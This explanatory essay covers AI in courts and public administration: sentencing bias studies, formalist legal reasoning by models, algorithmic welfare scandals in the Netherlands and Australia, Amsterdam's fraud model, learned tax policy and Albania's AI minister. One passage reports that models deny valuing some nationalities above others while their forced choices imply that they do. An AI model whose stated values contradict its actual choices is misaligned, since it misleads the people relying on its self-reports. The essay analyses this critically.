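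People balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When the researchers told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave. They disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just.

In a hypothetical case, a tenant has 30 days to appeal against her eviction but files on day 31 because she was in hospital. A judge who weighs the rule against the hardship might accept her appeal, hesitate if she had filed on day 60, and refuse if she had filed on day 300. A model that considers only the deadline refuses all three appeals, while one that considers only the hardship may accept all three, since she was just as ill each time. Changing the instruction switches the model from one policy to the other, but neither policy weighs the rule against the hardship as the judge does.

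This is a serious problem for anyone trying to give a model values by stating them in words. Many judges would describe their own job as applying the law, yet they would still forgive the tenant for being a day late. A court that told a model to "apply the law" could get harsher decisions than its judges have ever made, even if no one chose to be harsher. Whoever writes the instruction sets the balance between law and justice for every case the model decides.

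Better instructions help a little. Katz and Zamir found that the models became somewhat less formalist when asked to consider sympathy for the people in the case, or to predict what judges would decide instead of deciding the case themselves. Similar prompts failed on GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal. The models were still far more rigid than people, and asking for reasons or providing precedents affected people but made little difference to the models. Asking for a prediction also brings back the problem of learning from past judgments, because an accurate prediction reflects the judges' prejudices.

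Laws, like contracts, are incomplete, and legislators rely on judges to fill the gaps. If a statute sets a 30-day deadline with no exceptions, a formalist model will enforce it, while judges may quietly soften it. Following the statute as written is arguably what a legislature should want from a model, but legislators would then have to foresee cases such as a tenant who misses the deadline because she is in hospital, and write exceptions for them into the statute.

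The models' judgments about what is just can also differ from most people's. *AI and the Law*, Katz's account of his research, describes experiments about contracts in which one side fell into hardship. People sometimes gave up their legal rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally correct and morally right.

Models do respond to more than legal rules when they are told to play a character. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models act as jurors with various political outlooks in controversial American criminal cases, producing 432,000 decisions. The juror's assigned ideology strongly affected how severe the verdict was. Emotional statements by the defendant sometimes backfired because the simulated jurors took them as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. A court could therefore make a model less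 formalist by giving it a personality, but the court would have to choose which personality to give it.

Katz and Zamir tested three models from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may balance law and justice better. The choice-of-law results give little reason to expect this, since the newest models Posner and Saran tested followed the letter of the law most closely.

### Closer to the average judge than judges are

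Sentencing experiments produce numbers instead of rulings, which makes it easier to measure how much decisions vary. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study from the University of Haifa, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude models with 123 retired judges. All of them sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases, one involving rape and the other violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' sentences and were closer to the judges' average. The study suggests that models with the right prompts can sentence more accurately than people.

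Nobody knows the correct sentence in either case, so the study used the judges' average as a stand-in. This is sensible, but it makes the test easy for a model to pass. If five judges give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years for the same crime, the average is 6 years, and the judges are on average 2.4 years away from it. A model that always gives 7 years is one year away, so it scores better than the judges. A program that always printed "6 years" would get a perfect score without reading the file.

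According to the study, a model that passes this test is closer to any plausible correct sentence than the judges are on average. This holds for a model that matches the judges' average exactly, because the errors of harsh and lenient judges partly cancel out, but a model that only comes near the average can do worse than the judges. If the right sentence in the example is 4 years, the judges miss it by 2.8 years on average, and the model that always gives 7 years misses it by 3.

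A model that matches the judges' average decision also reproduces any bias they share, as a system trained on past judgments does, and this test would count that bias as accuracy.

### 177,100 versions of 1,100 judgments

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, also looked for such biases and judged the models much more harshly. They used a *counterfactual test*, changing one fact in a case, such as the defendant's sex, to see whether the decision changed. From 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, they tested 65 factors that should not affect the sentence. Some concerned the defendant or the victim, such as sex, education and wealth, and others concerned the trial, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the hearing online. The factors had 161 possible values in total, and writing each value into each judgment produced 177,100 versions.

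Researchers told 16 language models to act as judges proficient in Chinese law. Changing an irrelevant fact in a case changed the sentence in more than 15% of judgments on average.

Changes like these could be random, so the researchers also checked whether they consistently went in one direction. They compared versions of the same judgment, so differences between the crimes can't explain the results. For each factor, they compared one baseline value with the others, which gave 96 comparisons per model. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about five of the 96 would look like bias by chance, and the probability of ten or more is only about 2%. This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, though they reuse the same judgments. In the main analysis, 14 of 15 models showed more apparent biases than chance could plausibly explain.

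The biases often resembled those that earlier research had found in real courts. Where the defendant's sex mattered, models were generally more lenient towards women. Where household registration mattered, they were harsher on people registered in rural areas, as Chinese courts have been. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. The tests show that these effects are systematic, but not necessarily large.

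Models whose sentencing decisions were closer to those of real courts tended to be more biased. One explanation is that they had learned more from real courts, including the courts' prejudices. But the measure of bias counts statistically significant effects, which are harder to detect in a model whose answers are less consistent. Hu and colleagues found fewer significant biases in the less consistent models, and they suspect that randomness hides bias. Part of the link between accuracy and bias may therefore exist because bias is easier to detect in more consistent models.

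The models' sentences differed from the court's by about 65 months on average, and the average percentage error was 219%. A sentence can't be more than 100% shorter than the court's, so many of the models' sentences must have been far longer.

### Why the two studies disagree

The Haifa study and *LLMs on Trial* both measured accuracy and consistency, but they meant different things by them.

| | Haifa study | *LLMs on Trial* |
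|---|---|---|
| Cases | Two fictional cases | 1,100 real judgments, each in many versions |
| A sentence is accurate if it is close to | The average of 123 judges | What one court decided |
| A model is consistent if | Its sentences for the same case vary little | Its sentence stays the same when an irrelevant fact changes |

A single model can do well on one set of measures and badly on the other. For example, a model that always gives a man 6 years and a woman 5 for the same crime will look perfectly consistent when tested repeatedly on one case file. The problem appears only when someone changes the defendant's sex. The five invented judges might sentence men and women alike and still do much worse on the first test, because their sentences range from 2 to 10 years.

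The accuracy figures also depend on what the model's sentences are compared with. If one of those five judges decided the real case, a model that always gave their average of 6 years would have no error measured against that average, but would differ from the court's sentence by 2.4 years on average, or about 29 months. Disagreement between judges can therefore account for some of the 65-month error. It is unlikely to account for an average error of 219%, since the corresponding figure in this example is 63%.

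A second Haifa study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), found a strong correlation between models' sentences and real court sentences. Correlation alone does not show equal severity, since a model that tripled every court sentence would still correlate perfectly. But the study also found that the models were about as severe as the judges, which contradicts the result from China. The two studies used different cases, models and prompts. Hu and colleagues mostly tested small and medium-sized models without the step-by-step reasoning that many newer ones use. The one reasoning model they tried was not clearly fairer, and they found no sign that newer or larger models were less biased.

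Neither result shows how a particular model would sentence a given court's defendants. The court would need to test that model on its own cases and retest it whenever the supplier updated it.

### Biases that the explanation doesn't mention

A judge reviewing a model's draft may not be able to detect bias from the reasons it gives. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, a study of sexual orientation and sentencing, collected 3,236 recommended sentences from six models. Heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants, but none of the explanations mentioned sexual orientation. The gap in sentence length appeared mainly in cases where the defendant's orientation was relevant to the story, and a prompt setting out general legal principles reduced but did not eliminate it.

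This bias runs opposite to the old prejudices that people may expect models to repeat. Training meant to prevent prejudice may have overcorrected, or the models may have treated a history of discrimination as a reason for leniency. We can't tell which from the gap alone. Hu and colleagues also found that sexual orientation could affect the sentences a model gave. Chinese judgments don't usually record sexual orientation, so some biases must come from other training material.

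Racial bias is a clearer example of how bias can survive training. In a 2024 study, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in African American Vernacular English, a dialect associated with Black Americans, and in standard American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts that models described African Americans in mostly positive terms when the prompt named the group, but made negative judgments when only the dialect hinted at race. The gap was widest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models trained on human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues also found that, in hypothetical trials, models were more likely to convict speakers of the dialect and to sentence them to death.

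Those models are now old, but newer ones still show dialect bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All 19 rated texts in the dialect as less professional and their writers as less educated and less suitable to hire, though the hiring gap was statistically significant in only 14. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when a model compared texts in the two dialects directly. This could matter if a court asked a model to compare two defendants' statements.

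None of these newer studies asked models to sentence anyone, so they don't show whether today's models would repeat the results of the hypothetical trials, but they do give courts a reason to check. Defendants' own words appear in police interviews, letters to the judge and statements at sentencing, so deleting every mention of race from a file would not remove their dialect.

### What a counterfactual test can miss

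The counterfactual test is the best way to find such biases, because it shows what a model does regardless of the reasons it gives. One of its weaknesses is that many models give different answers to the same question, so a difference between a single pair of prison sentences may be due to chance. If repeated sentences for one case typically vary by about 6 months either side of their average, the difference between any two typically varies by about 8.5 months. A tester would then need roughly 140 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a real bias of 2 months.

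Testers can measure this background variation by changing something trivial. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), which tested ten models' attitudes to dialect in housing decisions, replaced the dialect statements with harmless ones, such as statements about liking red or blue. Dialect had only modestly larger effects than these trivial changes. Without that comparison, readers could easily have overestimated the bias.

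A finding of no bias also applies only to the task tested. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no measurable bias when models assessed patients' pain from short, clear descriptions. It points out that models from the same families have shown bias in other tasks, including recruitment and deciding which patients to treat first. A model that passes a test on short burglary cases may still be biased when it reads a 200-page file.

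The test can also miss bias that comes in through other facts. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) trained a model on court records and then changed one detail of each case at a time. The number of earlier cases against a defendant affected the model's predictions most, and characteristics such as race affected them least. But the test changed the defendant's race without changing the criminal record. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, a model can pass this test and still treat them more harshly because of their records.

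Finally, someone has to decide which facts should make no difference. Hu and colleagues therefore left some crimes out of some comparisons. A defendant's occupation is legally relevant in a bribery case, for example, so a model that considers it there is not biased. The war crimes experiment was also a counterfactual test. It varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which changed the judges' decisions but not the model's. The test can't show whether the judges or the model failed, because that depends on whether sympathy should count.

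### Does consistency make a judge objective?

Some judges and scholars hope that language models can make judging more objective. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has proposed that judges consider consulting them about the ordinary meaning of words. In one case he asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the outcome did not depend on the answer. Models are trained on vast amounts of everyday language, so supporters hope their answers reflect how people use a word rather than what a judge would like it to mean.

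Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject this hope for three reasons. First, working out a word's ordinary meaning takes discretion, and using a model doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to pick the model, write the question and decide how much context to include. Second, applying a legal term involves a judgment about what should happen, so even perfect knowledge of how people use "landscaping" would not establish that an insurer ought to pay. Third, meaning gathered from common usage has no democratic authority because nobody voted for it.

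A study of contract advice strongly supports the first objection, though it was not designed to test it. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 decisions by five models on whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable deal if they could fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 recommended it 3.9% of the time. Both models were highly consistent, but they gave opposite advice. A court that chose one of them would also be choosing a view about whether promises matter beyond the money at stake.

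*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) concludes that agreement between models does not show that their judgments are valid. The study had three recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, grade legal answers about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with each other far more than the human graders did, but they were following a pattern that the humans did not share.

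Human judges also make discretionary choices, and they make them less consistently than a model does. A defender of AI judging could fairly say that a model at least treats the next defendant the same way, and that testers can run it thousands of times to learn what it chooses. These are advantages if the choices are good, but consistency makes the harm worse if they are bad. A defendant facing a harsh human judge may get a lenient one next time, or may persuade an appeal court that sees things differently. If every court uses the same model, the same mistake affects every defendant, and an appeal court using that model is likely to repeat it.

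## What has happened when algorithms shaped benefits, taxes and public services?

Benefit agencies handle far more cases than courts do, so a fault in one of their systems can affect tens of thousands of households before anyone corrects it. This happened to parents who claimed childcare benefit in the Netherlands.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 Dutch households received state childcare benefit, according to the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. From 2013 the tax authority, which pays the benefit, gave applications a risk score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the score estimated how likely an application was to be inaccurate. Staff checked high-scoring applications by hand, with no information about why the score was high.

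The model used a few dozen indicators and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Amnesty found that the model considered whether applicants had Dutch citizenship and gave higher scores to those without it (DutchNews.nl, 2021), though press accounts often say that dual nationality counted against parents. A low income also raised the score, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the data protection authority called the processing of nationality data discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

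The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Demands for repayment pushed some families into poverty, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

The score influenced which families the authority checked, but a separate rule determined how much they lost. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A family that received €10,000 but had no receipt for €200 of its share would have to repay all €10,000, compared with about €200 under a proportionate rule. If a high score doubled this family's chance of a check from 2% to 4%, its expected loss would rise from €200 to €400 under the Dutch rule and from €4 to €8 under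 the proportionate one.

In this example, the recovery rule multiplies the harm by 50, and the score doubles it. The real proportions are unknown, but the recovery rule probably accounts for most of the money that families lost. The score is probably one reason those families were so often migrants, but not the only one, because fraud teams also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, whatever their scores.

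The rule would have applied even without the model. Judges upheld it for years, and the head of the data protection authority called the highest administrative court's rulings against parents "of an unprecedented seriousness", according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). A parliamentary inquiry later blamed the government for acting illegally, and members of parliament and the press for whipping up alarm about fraud, as DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports.

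### Robodebt, a rule that learned nothing

Australia did comparable damage with simple arithmetic. Between 2015 and 2019, a scheme that became known as Robodebt looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight. If that was more than the person had reported while claiming, the agency demanded repayment unless they could prove the figure wrong.

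Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But the scheme averages her yearly income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight, which would cut the benefit by $400, and so it bills her $5,200 for the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing.

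The calculation is accurate only for people with a steady income, but those with irregular work are the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. In approving a settlement in 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

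Robodebt's flaw was that it used average income as a proxy for actual income, a rule anyone could have read in one line. The scheme had no training data to contain a bias and no hidden weights. This transparency made it easy to criticise, but it ran for about four years because the officials responsible did not act on the criticism.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model

Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal when it began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. Caseworkers were sending suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people at home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped that a model would flag fewer people and find more of the applications with errors.

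Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. Its developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national register of government algorithms (the Algorithm Register), one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

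Amsterdam also gave journalists several versions of the model and ran tests for them on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports the original version's results on four measures of fairness.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
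| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Only the second row favours non-Dutch applicants. The city chose the third, the *false positive share*, because it wanted needless investigations to burden every group equally. It rejected the second as a measure of efficiency that captured too little of the effect on vulnerable people.

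The city's choice of measure allowed unequal treatment of honest applicants. Judging by the figures, about 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants had something worth investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would satisfy the city's measure but flag 28% of Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 37% of non-Dutch ones. The rate would be higher for non-Dutch applicants because a smaller share of them had nothing to investigate.

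In a first test on real applications, with no consequences for the applicants, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people 30% more often than Dutch people. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

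The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. If each of the 40 is given a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of 0.83, both groups count as having about 50 applicants worth investigating. The other 60 Western applicants are given a weight of 0.83 and the other 40 non-Western applicants a weight of 1.25, so each group still counts as about 100 people. A model trained on these data should be less likely to treat facts associated with a non-Western nationality as signs of an error.

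On the old applications, this almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's tests. But the gap on the measure the city had rejected grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing broad groups could leave smaller ones, such as migrant women, worse off without anyone noticing.

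The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications with errors. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed, since 1,600 applicants is a small sample for such comparisons. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of everyone, a gap of 22% would mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

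In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Its manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another year to improve the model, but he accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate.

Stopping Smart Check was cautious, but it sent applicants back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured and done little to correct. According to the Pulitzer Center article, Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had opposed Smart Check from the start, because screening everyone seemed disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

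### Health costs in place of health needs

A model used to identify people who need help can still miss them. American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complicated illnesses. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such score at a large hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

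The score did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The score therefore underestimated their needs. At the score level where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

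This is a case of label bias. To test the remedy, the researchers trained three models on the same data, each to predict a different outcome, then looked at who scored in the top 3%.

| Outcome the model predicts | Black patients' share of the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency care | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

The company that made the score repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. When the company and the researchers changed the label to combine health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84%. (Reports often say that correcting the bias would raise Black patients' share of the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a separate simulation, which swapped healthier white patients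 above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it.)

The repair was possible because the hospital also had records of diagnoses and laboratory tests. These may also miss some illness among people who rarely see a doctor, but they reflect patients' needs much more closely than bills do. Courts trying to replace arrest as a label have no equally good record of who committed crimes.

### A tax policy learned in a simulation

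Some researchers have gone further and let a system design the policy itself. *The AI Economist* (2020), by Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce, describes a simulated economy in which four workers of differing skill gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. Each worker learns by trial and error to earn as much as possible for as little effort as possible, while a "planner" learns to set income tax rates and shares the revenue equally among them.

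The planner's objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total money in the economy. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and ranges from 0 when one person has everything to 1 when everyone has the same amount.

Multiplying the two seems to balance them, but it contains a strong value judgment. Call the four workers' money *x*₁ to *x*₄, from poorest to richest. Scaled as above, the inequality measure times the total is (3*x*₄ + *x*₃ − *x*₂ − 3*x*₁)/3. Subtracting this from the total gives

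equality × productivity = 2*x*₁ + (4/3)*x*₂ + (2/3)*x*₃

An extra coin for the poorest worker adds 2 to the objective and an extra coin for the richest adds nothing, so the richest worker's earnings count only if they benefit the others. Many people would defend this priority for the poor, but few would notice it in the phrase "equality times productivity". The objective also doesn't account for how hard anyone works.

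In the simulation, the planner's taxes scored 16% higher on this objective than the best alternative, a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though the workers learned to lower their tax by alternating between years of high and low income. But when the researchers tried a learned tax schedule on people recruited online, who played a simpler version of the game, it balanced equality and productivity only about as well as Saez's formula.

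The usefulness of a tax simulation depends on how accurately it models people's response to the tax. In Saez's work, the top tax rate that raises the most revenue is 1/(1 + *ae*). Here *a* measures how top incomes are spread, and is about 1.5 in the United States, while *e* is the percentage by which high earners' income rises when the share they keep rises by 1%. This rate is 73% if *e* is 0.25, 57% if it is 0.5, and 40% if it is 1. Economists still disagree about *e*. Simulating workers doesn't resolve the disagreement, because their response depends on how the programmers made them value money and effort, and the simulation has no companies, inheritance or emigration.

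### A redistribution rule trained on votes

In *Human-Centred Mechanism Design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a system to find a way of sharing money that people would vote for, instead of choosing the objective themselves. In their game, four players receive different amounts and choose how much to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among them.

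The researchers first recorded how people played and voted under various rules. They trained simulated players to imitate this behaviour, then trained a redistribution rule to win as many of the simulated votes as possible. Finally, they asked new groups of people to play under both the learned rule and a rival rule, then vote for one of them. The learned rule won majorities against three standard rules. It partly made up for the unequal start, and it gave little to players who contributed only a small part of what they had.

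An invented round shows how the standard rules differ. One rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5. Three poor players have 2 coins each and contribute all of them. The fund then holds 11 coins, which grow to 17.6.

| How the fund is divided | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| By amount contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| By share of starting money contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

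If everyone votes for their own gain, the last rule wins three votes to one. The rich player puts in 5 coins, gets back 2.5, and can never outvote the others. The rich player's only protection is to stop contributing, which would leave the poor players with at most 3.2 each. A rule designed only to win votes will therefore give the minority just enough to keep it contributing.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which political theorists call the tyranny of the majority. The rich minority in the game has something to withhold, but a poor or disabled minority in a real country may not, and training a system to win votes would do nothing to make it protect that minority. Adding rights that no vote can remove would help, but the votes can't determine what those rights should be.

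### The value of a life, as implied by a language model

A government that asks a language model to rank policies may get a ranking that gives outcomes weights nobody chose. Mantas Mazeika and co-authors, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), tried to measure such weights. They asked models thousands of times to choose between two outcomes, such as saving some number of people from a terminal illness in one country or some number in another. They used the answers to estimate each outcome's *utility*, a number for how strongly a model favours it. They found that the preferences of larger models were surprisingly consistent with one another.

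Exchange rates calculated from GPT-4o's answers implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. Asking a model directly whether it values some nationalities above others usually produces a denial.

The calculation assumes that the utility of saving *N* people in a country is *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *b* depends on the country. If *a* is the same for both countries, the two outcomes are equally good when

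*N*(US)/*N*(Japan) = e^((*b*(Japan) − *b*(US))/*a*)

An exchange rate of ten to one requires a gap of 2.3 between the two values of *b* when *a* is 1, but only 0.46 when *a* is 0.2. A large exchange rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one country, or that it favours that country slightly and the number of people has little effect on its choices.

Other researchers doubt that the preferences are stable enough to count as values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that small changes in how questions about values were presented greatly changed models' answers. When they revisited the comparison of lives and let the model answer that it had no preference, it mostly did. Forcing a choice can make a model that is nearly indifferent appear to rank the options.

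Mazeika and co-authors had run their own checks and reported similar preferences when they translated or reworded the questions. The two findings are compatible, because a slight leaning can persist across translations and still disappear when a model may answer "equal". The instability matters for a ministry, because asking a model which of two aid programmes to fund would also be a forced choice, and the wording of the request could decide the answer. The ministry could avoid this by stating the weights itself, for instance that every life counts the same, and checking that the model's rankings follow them.

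### What Albania's AI minister decides

Governments have so far handed over much less to AI than some announcements suggest. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI system called Diella the minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. He promised tenders "100% free of corruption", as Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* reported.

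Diella began as an assistant on the government's website and was technically still a chatbot five months after its appointment as minister, according to Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026). A year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and officials had only just finished the technical specifications. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* adds that prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella for allegedly rigging tenders, though nothing suggests that anyone used Diella to do so. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who would be accountable for Diella's decisions.

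There is no public evidence that Diella has ever chosen the winner of a contract. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. In November 2026 Rama said that work on the new system was about to start, and the government described a process in which people would still make the decisions, according to the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he also announced a second system, Gjoni, and said that anyone with doubts would be able to check the process by hand.

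In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to draft and revise laws, with people approving the result. By late 2026 no government was publicly known to have let an AI system set a tax rate, a benefit rule or a budget on its own.

A system may still have considerable power even if a human must approve its decisions. Rama wants Diella to oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of maximum prices and the evaluation of bids. A specification can settle a tender before anyone compares the offers. For example, if only one company makes a scanner that meets the specification, the official who signs the contract is approving a choice that was made when the specification was written.

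## Who should choose the values, and who answers for the decision?

An official who signs a decision that an AI system prepared is legally responsible for it, but may have had no part in choosing the values behind it. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether the signature is enough. Some want a person to make the decision, while at least one prominent scholar would accept a machine's decision without a human signature.

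### Three views of machine judges

Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, holds that everyone has a right to a human judge. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025), she derives this from the right to an independent and impartial tribunal, which human rights law treats as absolute. The judges she consulted agreed that AI must never replace a person in making final decisions. Some said that family cases need human understanding, some that a defendant's dignity requires a human to determine their guilt, and some that AI can't reason and so can't give a reasoned decision. Satterthwaite also cites a 2025 ruling in which Pakistan's Supreme Court traced the legitimacy of courts to the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened".

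Philosophical versions of this view don't depend on how well the machine performs. According to a law blogger's account, *John Roberts* (2014), the Canadian legal scholars Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen argued that a robot could not be a judge even if it believed it was human and fooled everyone it met. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) cites Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson as sharing its intuition against AI judges. They argue from equality that, in a democracy, a judge should be someone who could one day be the defendant. Unlike a language model, a human judge who sends someone to prison faces the prospect that the same law could send her there.

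These arguments are hard to accept if the machine is better at the job. Suppose human judges wrongly detain 60 of every 1,000 defendants, and a machine that is no worse in other respects would wrongly detain 40. Insisting on a human judge then jails 20 more harmless people for every 1,000 defendants. Requiring human judges can also mean a long wait for a decision. Brazil has more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment, and Satterthwaite reports that many people think an AI tool that speeds up the work is a fair trade there.

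Defenders of a right to a human judge can reply that fair trials already sacrifice some accuracy. Courts throw out confessions that police obtained by force, even if the confessions are true. A state could also let defendants waive the right, so that anyone who trusted the machine more could choose it. But defendants would have to be able to choose freely, and a man in jail who can have a machine today or a judge in six months will probably take the machine to avoid the wait. Satterthwaite says that even people with small claims should not have to give up a human decision.

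On a second view, machines may advise as long as a person decides. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft the court published for comment, would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment". Supporters hope judges will gain speed and consistency without losing the power to show mercy.

Satterthwaite doubts that human review always works. A judge can't look inside a model to see whether flawed data shaped its answer, and repeating the model's work would use up the time it saved. An AI summary that plays down one witness's evidence can influence the result before the judge has formed a view. People also tend to defer to a computer's suggestion. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the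 force of a crash.

Courts could reduce this problem by using AI only for work that is quicker to check than to do. A judge can check in a minute whether a cited case exists, but she would have to read 5,000 pages to be sure that a summary of them left out nothing important. Courts could also ask judges to record a provisional decision before seeing the system's advice, which would show how often the advice changed their minds.

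The law professor Eugene Volokh defends a third view in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argues that we should in principle accept software as a judge if it could regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions and engineers could protect it from hackers. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* explains that a panel of people would compare the opinions, and that Volokh cares about the quality of the result rather than whether the machine thinks like a person. In a Reason blog post, also titled *Chief Justice Robots*, he introduced his article as "more futurism than law". GPT-5's perfect score on the choice-of-law case makes his condition seem less remote, although that experiment tested whether the answers were legally correct, not whether the opinions were persuasive.

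A persuasive opinion can still justify a biased decision, since the bias may not show in the reasons. Someone who agrees with Volokh could answer that human judges' opinions hide biases too, and that testers can run counterfactual tests on a model but not on a judge in a real case. This is a good answer, but it means that a writing competition isn't enough, because the panel would also need to see the results of those tests.

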